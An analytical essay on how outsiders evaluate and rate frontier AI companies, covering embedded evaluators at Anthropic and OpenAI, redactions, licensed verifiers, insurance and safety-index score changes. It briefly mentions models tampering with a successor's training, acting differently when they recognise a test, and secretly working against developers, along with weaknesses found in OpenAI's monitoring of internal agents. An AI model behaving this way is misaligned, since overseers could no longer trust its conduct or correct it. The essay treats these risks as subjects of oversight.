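Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo adds that tests of a final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

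Reviews by METR, the non-profit that introduced safety frameworks, show what reviewers can learn from access to a company's non-public material. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) read the report and non-public material and found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this claim. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. A rater would therefore have marked Anthropic down if it was grading the company's reasoning, but not if it was grading the risk.

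The next risk report, in August, had a public and a private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one private indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but concluded that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version could not have known how close the speed-up was to a factor of two.

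### Why a public ranking discourages openness

A company that expects a public ranking has a reason to hide anything that would lower its rank. A member of Redwood Research who posts on the forum LessWrong as Buck thinks rankings make sense if the main goal is to pressure companies. Leaving them out may work better when the main goal is to learn how large the risks are, because companies will then share more.

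Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to Buck, METR deliberately made the companies very hard to compare and did not disclose which companies some of the findings applied to. An official could learn about the industry's risks from the report but would struggle to use it to choose which company to inspect.

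Low marks for missing evidence give companies a reason to disclose more, but they can make a rater less credible when a careful company publishes little. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch initially rated Google poorly on security because the company disclosed little, and that some people at Google DeepMind then found the whole scorecard less credible.

An assessor with access has a different problem, because the company can withdraw that access. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An assessor with other work and other sources of income has less to lose by offending a company.

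### METR's six staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

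METR had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Anthropic didn't pay METR for this work but let it use its models for free.

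The public has to take much of that conclusion on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR could report both decisions but could not overrule them.

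Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal authority. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But METR did publish findings that were awkward for Anthropic, which suggests that it can be at least some check on the company.

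Anthropic has a more obvious conflict of interest with Accenture, the consulting firm it named as an evaluator in September. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluations, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

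### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four organisations has a separate task.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether training encourages models to work secretly against their developers, whether models do so in tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away.
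- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It also plans to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. In an earlier three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
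- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication or remove confidential information. The terms differ by assessor.

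| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can redact | Sensitive information in set categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the assessor say that redactions mattered? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A further limit | Anthropic decides what falls in the categories | Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

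*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with power over the company will see findings that the public can't.

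Transluce also says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. This could easily deter the employees with the most important things to say. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

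### What a rating could take from an inside assessment

A rater could add a mark for whether a company kept its commitments, which SaferAI can't judge from a framework. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes an approach that would suit this well, in which evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims, try to verify or falsify them, and report the result publicly. A rater could then record each commitment as kept, broken or unchecked.

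Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies' claims are currently too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have evaluators produce and publish new evidence. She also wants outsiders to be able to judge how well an evaluator did the job, which they can't do from a verdict alone. Raters need both verified claims and published evidence, because a verified promise is quite easy to turn into a score, but only published evidence would let them check whether two evaluators had applied the same standard.

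The score a rater gives to unchecked commitments can determine whether a company lets an evaluator in. Suppose a rater gives 100 points for a commitment that an evaluator confirms, 0 for a broken one and 50 for one that nobody has checked. A company that thinks it has a 40% chance of passing would expect 40 points if it let the evaluator in, so it would do better to refuse. If the rater lowers the score for unchecked commitments to 20, the same company would do better to agree. A careful company that refuses for good reasons would also get 20, so the rater should label the score as a lack of evidence rather than a finding of bad conduct.

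Raters can compare the terms on which companies give evaluators access, even when they can't compare the evaluators' findings. SaferAI found no framework in which a company promised not to interfere with evaluators' findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have now accepted some limits on such interference, and a rater that looked beyond the frameworks could score those limits. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and a rater could ask every evaluator to do the same.

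### Licensed verifiers

A company that can revoke its evaluators' access will always have some power over them. One proposed remedy, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets", is to make outside checks compulsory but have private firms carry them out. The government would decide what safety outcomes it wants and license firms to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these firms, which would compete for their business and answer to the government for the results. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than officials and can update their standards faster than a legislature.

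AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes versions of this idea that several American states have considered. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five licensed verifiers, whose approval would help a company in court without fully protecting it. California's SB 813, which would have shielded companies from some lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards, failed this year. The federal FRONTIER Act would also require verifiers to have a licence, and would require the largest developers to hire them.

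The main objection in AI Frontiers is that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies. The problem is worse for AI in one respect, because a verifier would have only a handful of possible clients and could hardly afford to lose one.

Hadfield's answer is the licence, which the government can take away from a verifier that is too lenient. Whether this works depends on how often the government would notice. Suppose a weak developer pays its verifier $20 million a year, and the verifier's licence is worth $100 million in future profits. The verifier risks losing the licence if it approves the developer and the client if it doesn't. Approval pays whenever

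chance of losing the licence × $100 million < $20 million

or, in other words, whenever the chance is below 20%. Disasters are too rare to expose most lenient verifiers, so officials would have to repeat some of the inspections themselves. They would then need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to spare them.

### Insurance as a rating with money attached

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay the claims. Credit rating agencies didn't have to repay investors when they gave bad bonds good grades.

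A premium could work as a rating because it turns an insurer's opinion of a company into a price. Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover, and an insurer thinks that one developer has a 0.5% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, while a more careful one has a 0.2% chance. If the insurer adds 40% for its costs and profit, the premiums are:

Less careful developer: 0.5% × $10 billion × 1.4 = $70 million a year

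More careful developer: 0.2% × $10 billion × 1.4 = $28 million a year

The careful developer saves $42 million a year. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than six hours, so the price of insurance alone might not change developers' behavior much. Insurers would have more influence through the conditions they set for coverage. If a developer can't legally operate without insurance, an insurer can insist on inspecting it first, and a developer that every insurer turns down has to stop operating.

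Because cover is limited, insurers don't gain from safeguards that only reduce losses above the limit. Suppose a safeguard would reduce the damage from a possible disaster from $5 trillion to $50 billion. The public would benefit enormously, but an insurer with a $10 billion limit would pay $10 billion either way, so it has no reason to offer a discount for the safeguard. Raising the limit helps only as far as insurers have the money to pay, and none could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

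Rare disasters are also hard to price. Car insurers can learn from millions of accidents, but AI insurers would have very few large claims to learn from. If ten developers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year, there would be a 90% chance that none of them had one in a decade. If the risk were ten times higher, that chance would still be 37%. An insurer could therefore learn little from a clean record and would have to rely on evidence about each company's safeguards, much as raters do now. A flaw in one popular model could also lead to thousands of claims at once, whereas insurers normally rely on most customers not claiming in the same year.

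Insurance works better for frequent, moderate harms that victims can trace and sue over, such as bad medical advice or a data leak. It also works only if companies are liable. A law like SB 813 would have weakened it by giving certified companies some protection from lawsuits.

The two proposals could still fit together if the insurer, rather than the developer, hired the verifier. American nuclear plants have a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, their owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit plants and grade them. The grades influence what the plants pay for insurance, and the industry's chief executives see how their plants compare, but the public doesn't. Companies can therefore be open with the inspectors and still feel some pressure from a ranking. But nobody outside the industry can use the grades, including the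 investors and customers whom AI raters hope to reach.

### Assurance levels

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the auditing institute AVERI. He and his colleagues have proposed making inside assessments easier to compare by giving each audit an AI Assurance Level, which indicates how much confidence the audit can support. The levels range from time-limited audits to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Buck lists this proposal as combining access to confidential evidence with easy comparison between companies.

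A high level would mean that the auditors had looked thoroughly, and a company with terrible safeguards could still receive one. So a rating would need to show the level next to the grade, much as a poll is reported with its margin of error. A company with a C from a deep audit might well deserve more trust than one with a B based only on its published policy. Buyers and officials could also use the levels to interpret reports as different as those from Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI and METR's longer work at Anthropic.

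An audit at any of these levels would still need the company's consent. A company could choose a shallow audit and advertise that it had passed, unless customers or the law required a minimum level.

### When one displaces the other

Ratings and inside verification are most useful together when they cover different things. A rater can show which commitments a company has made and how they compare with its competitors'. An evaluator with access can check whether the company keeps its commitments and report the result in a form the rater can use. Raters can also put pressure on companies that refuse access, which is hard for an evaluator who needs an invitation from the company.

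Inside verification starts to displace ratings if companies use it as a reason to publish less. A developer could tell customers that they no longer need the details because METR has seen everything. Raters would lose their evidence, and the public would get a conclusion it couldn't check. To prevent this, raters should give companies credit for what they let evaluators publish, and little or none for access alone.

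Ratings can also discourage verification. If a rater lowers a company's grade whenever an evaluator finds a problem, but doesn't penalize companies that have no evaluators, companies have good reason to keep evaluators out. Under such a rater, Anthropic would have done better not to let METR read its private risk report.

The SAFE AI Act would give a government inspector the legal right to enter the companies it covers, which would make both less important for those companies. Until an inspector has that right, ratings based on public evidence will matter most for the companies least likely to invite anyone in. Mistral and DeepSeek didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, so they seem unlikely to let six outsiders work in their offices.

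## Whether rated AI companies have changed

Raters have graded the largest developers several times, and some scores have risen. But a higher score isn't evidence that ratings work if the rater changed what it measured or the company would have improved anyway. Few of the increases so far avoid both problems.

### Two ratings that changed their tests

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose, has the longest record. Its average rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues say the fall reversed earlier progress, but they had also rewritten many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14.

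The new companies don't explain the whole decline, because six companies that the researchers had also scored in 2024 did worse. Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37, an average of 15.5. New indicators may account for part of that, but some companies did disclose less. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

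The rise from 2023 to 2024 is better evidence that an index can change what companies do. The researchers used the same 100 indicators in both years, but in 2024 they asked each company to submit a report on its own practices. On average, companies released new information on 16.6 indicators, and every company scored in both years released some. The companies wrote these reports for the index, so they probably wouldn't have released most of this information without it. Some of it took little effort to release. For example, several companies just clarified that they used no human labour to create training data.

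Anthropic and Mistral had cooperated before but didn't submit reports in 2025, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking may discourage the worst secrecy without starting the "race to the top" that supporters of grading hope for.

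SaferAI's marks for Anthropic and Google DeepMind fell between 2024 and 2025. In the same period, SaferAI stopped counting research papers and model reports, so both companies could have lost marks without changing anything. xAI's case is clearer, because its August 2025 rewrite weakened its promises a month after SaferAI had rated the draft.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has scored six companies in all four editions of its AI Safety Index: *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

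| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average of the six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Number of indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
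| Number of reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C on the Future of Life Institute's 2026 scorecard means almost nothing. Its score dropped by 0.03, just enough to cross the 2.3 boundary between the two grades.

The largest gains came between the first two editions, when the institute changed the Index most. In 2024, the domain on transparency covered lobbying, testimony to policymakers and what a company's leaders said about catastrophic risk. By July 2025 the institute had moved lobbying to another domain and added indicators such as whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models. Anthropic's grade in this domain went from a D+ to an A-. As each domain is a sixth of the total, that alone added about:

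(3.7 − 1.3) ÷ 6 = 0.4

Anthropic's overall score rose by 0.51, but most of that rise came from a domain that no longer measured the same things. That domain also accounted for about half of OpenAI's rise and more than all of Google DeepMind's.

The last two editions are easier to compare. The institute kept all 35 indicators and added two, and six of the seven reviewers in 2026 had served on the previous panel. Both new indicators were in current harms, where xAI had already failed, so they can't explain why its score nearly halved. It also did worse in four of the other five domains. Meta improved overall even though its grade for current harms fell. Reviewers credited Meta with more internal and external testing, and noticed a change in its attitude to risk after a leadership reshuffle. New managers could easily have made these changes without prompting from a rater.

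Scores can change a lot even when the indicators are similar. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year, although the company never published a safety framework. In the edition where it scored 1.02, reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that Chinese regulation requires. A change of half a point may therefore reflect what reviewers chose to credit as much as what the company did.

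### What happened to the July 2025 recommendations

Tracking companies' responses to specific recommendations is more informative than tracking their overall scores. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed improvements that companies could make "with relatively modest effort". The evidence in its 2026 edition shows how much progress the companies had made a year later.

| Recommendation | Company | Position by July 2026 |
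|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic | Published a policy covering only breaches of its safety framework |
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Not done |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Not done |
| Strengthen the draft safety framework | xAI | Published a final version, but with no procedure linking danger thresholds to release decisions |
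| Do more risk assessment and publish the results | Meta, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek | Some progress at Meta, "gaping holes" at xAI, little to assess at the other two |
| Publish test results for models without safeguards | Google DeepMind | Probably done, since the institute credits the three leaders as a group with testing such versions |
| Bring DeepMind's safety team and Google's policy team closer together | Google DeepMind | Reviewers still saw a gap between its chief executive's words and Google's lobbying |
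| Publish a concrete plan for controlling human-level AI | All | Not done |

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the best candidate for a change that the Index caused. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), Anthropic said it expected "to share more publicly in the near future." The form asked companies with a private policy to explain why they kept it private, but Anthropic gave no explanation and didn't mention the Index's recommendation. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records the promise to share more, and Anthropic kept that promise in December 2025.

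But AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, was also campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, as described in its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The campaign began in July 2025, the same month as the institute's recommendation, so the timing doesn't show which of them persuaded Anthropic, if either did.

AIWI says Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That may understate the pressure from regulators. California had already passed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, mentions publishing the policy online as one sign of a healthy risk culture. Neither made publication compulsory, but both gave Anthropic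 a reason to have a policy fit to publish.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received the same recommendation and didn't publish a whistleblowing policy. AIWI's campaign covered them too. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said one AI company, which he didn't name, had responded with a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after a public row over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements. The rating can't have caused that, because the first Index came out two months later.

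Publishing a policy doesn't necessarily make it better. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's published policy 5.7 out of 10 for quality and Google's unpublished one 5.6, based on Google's survey answers. Both policies got zero for staff training, outside certification and measuring whether the system works.

Anthropic also dropped two practices despite the institute's praise for them. In July 2025 it was the only company that had run trials with human participants to measure biological risk, and it didn't train its models on users' data. By December it had left human trials out of its latest round of risk assessment and moved towards training on users' conversations by default.

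### Who answers the survey

Tegmark told Axios that the Index influences companies, citing as evidence that more of them now answer its survey. In 2024, only xAI and Zhipu AI answered. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta referred the institute to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. In 2025, five of the eight rated companies answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai. Cumming (2025) called this "a win for transparency" in the institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. In 2026, the number stayed at five, out of nine companies, because Meta started answering and xAI stopped.

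The increase may be partly because the survey shrank from 85 questions in 2024 to about 35 since then. Companies also had a small incentive to answer from the start. In 2024 the institute lowered the transparency grade by one step for companies that didn't engage, which reduced their overall score by about 0.05 points.

Some answers to the institute's questions contained information that companies hadn't published elsewhere. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta gave details of their whistleblowing rules, and the institute publishes the answers in full. As with the 2024 transparency reports, companies disclosed more because a rater asked them to. But when the institute asked about outside testing in 2025, Anthropic replied with links to its existing documents, and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions in 2026.

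Meta is the clearest example of a company doing what a rater asked. In December 2025 the institute told Meta to complete the survey. Meta did so for the next edition, and its grade for information sharing rose from a D- to a D+. However, completing the survey is one of the recommendations that matter least for safety.

xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey, after responding to all three earlier ones. This can explain only a little of its lower score, because the survey has little weight. But the institute had to judge xAI's whistleblowing rules partly from its previous answers. If companies with poor grades stop responding, the institute will lose information about the companies it is most worried about.

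Tegmark could still be right about internal discussions, which companies rarely publish. Confirming his claim would require interviews or internal documents showing that staff changed a decision because of the Index. Internal discussions also may not lead to action. Tegmark told Krishan that people inside the companies "feel really trapped in this race" and that only binding standards for everyone can work.

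### The retreat from pause commitments

While some companies were answering surveys, four weakened the promise that could have restricted them most. Anthropic did so on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the old policy, it had promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability and the required safeguards weren't ready.

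*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, gives the company's two main reasons for dropping this promise. The first is a collective action problem. If Anthropic paused to build safeguards while its competitors carried on, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

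The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. They include security strong enough to stop a government from stealing its models. It also added three things:

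- Risk reports every three to six months, which explain why it decided to go ahead with its models and also cover some models that only its own staff use.
- A public roadmap of safety goals, which it doesn't treat as binding.
- A commitment to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to Anthropic's new policy, mainly because they thought it made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later became more positive because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to promise less without publishing more.

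Raters want to encourage behaviour like Anthropic's promise to match competitors, since it commits the company to copying good practice. But a competitor's existing safeguard is fairly safe to copy, because the competitor has already shown that a company can sustain it. A pause would help competitors and harm Anthropic, and no plausible grade could make up for that harm.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found similar retreats at other companies. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had also backed away from its own. Within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All of these offers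 depend on other companies stopping at the same time, under terms that everyone could verify, and no company has offered to stop first.

After its retreat, Anthropic's overall score in the Index fell by only 0.01 and its grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-, even though one reviewer wrote that the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Meta's grade for frameworks also rose, from a D+ to a C-. Anthropic's higher grade may be a fair judgement of the whole document, because reviewers also credited its detailed thresholds and its plans for outside review. But it means that a company can give up its most demanding promise and still get a higher grade for its safety framework.

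Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed their earlier bans on military uses of their models. The institute included an indicator for military work in the first edition, dropped it from both 2025 editions and restored it in 2026. The Index therefore put no direct pressure on companies over military work for much of the period when they were changing these policies.

This evidence suggests that competition influences companies more than a poor grade does when the two conflict. Ratings may still have some effect, because without them companies might have abandoned their promises sooner or more completely.

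### How companies respond to outside tests

Besides rating a company, outsiders can tell it about problems by testing specific models and reporting the results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines such tests by government institutes, academics and independent evaluators. Stephen Casper and three colleagues at the centre identified 1,120 findings in 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026.

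The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a real hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

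They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. Companies had visibly responded to only 25.

The researchers also looked for effects on policy. They documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action. That is discouraging for raters who hope governments will act when companies don't.

The true response rate is probably higher than 14%. A company may fix a flaw without announcing it, especially if the details would help attackers, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 apparently ignored findings, the response rate would be:

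(25 + 77) ÷ 179 = 57%

The Belfer Center study therefore shows that the public can rarely confirm that a company acted on a warning, but it does not show how often companies act. The researchers conclude that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

The study is only indirect evidence about ratings. A test result should be easier to act on than a grade, because it identifies a flaw in a particular model, whereas improving a low governance grade may require a company to reorganise itself. If companies rarely acknowledge even specific warnings, raters shouldn't assume that vaguer ones are working. But a public ranking against competitors may embarrass a company more than a technical report that few people read.

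### A test that would isolate a rating's effect

A rater could measure its own influence by withholding some of its recommendations. The Future of Life Institute already writes recommendations for each company, so it could run this experiment as part of a regular edition of its ratings.

1. It writes ten recommendations for each of twelve companies, with a clear standard for deciding whether the company has met each one.
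2. It picks five for each company at random and publishes them with the grades. A third party keeps the other five sealed.
3. A year later, assessors who don't know which recommendations were public check all 120.
4. The institute compares how many of the published and sealed recommendations the companies carried out.

New laws, campaigns and changes of management would affect both sets of recommendations about equally, so any large difference between them would probably come from publication. This comparison would avoid the problem with Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, where several groups had pushed for the same change at once.

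Suppose companies carried out 10% of the sealed recommendations and 30% of the published ones. With 60 in each group, the standard error, a measure of how much the gap might vary by chance, would be about:

√((0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 60) + (0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 60)) = 0.07

The gap of 0.20 would be nearly three times that, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But if publication raised the rate only from 10% to 15%, the institute would need to combine several years of results to tell the effect from chance.

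SaferAI couldn't run this test with its current criteria, because it has already published a suggested improvement for each of them, but it could use new ones. The assessors should check what companies do as well as what they write, ideally with help from evaluators who have inside access. Otherwise the test might show only that ratings make companies edit their documents.

The experiment would measure the effect of publishing a recommendation, but a company may also change its behavior because it is being rated. To study that, a rater could choose at random which unrated developers to add first, then compare them with those still waiting. The natural experiment with KLD's environmental ratings worked in a similar way, but it covered hundreds of firms. There are too few AI developers for a precise answer.

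The institute would also have to exclude urgent problems from the draw. It could reasonably wait a year to give advice about publishing a policy, but not to warn about a model that helps people make weapons.
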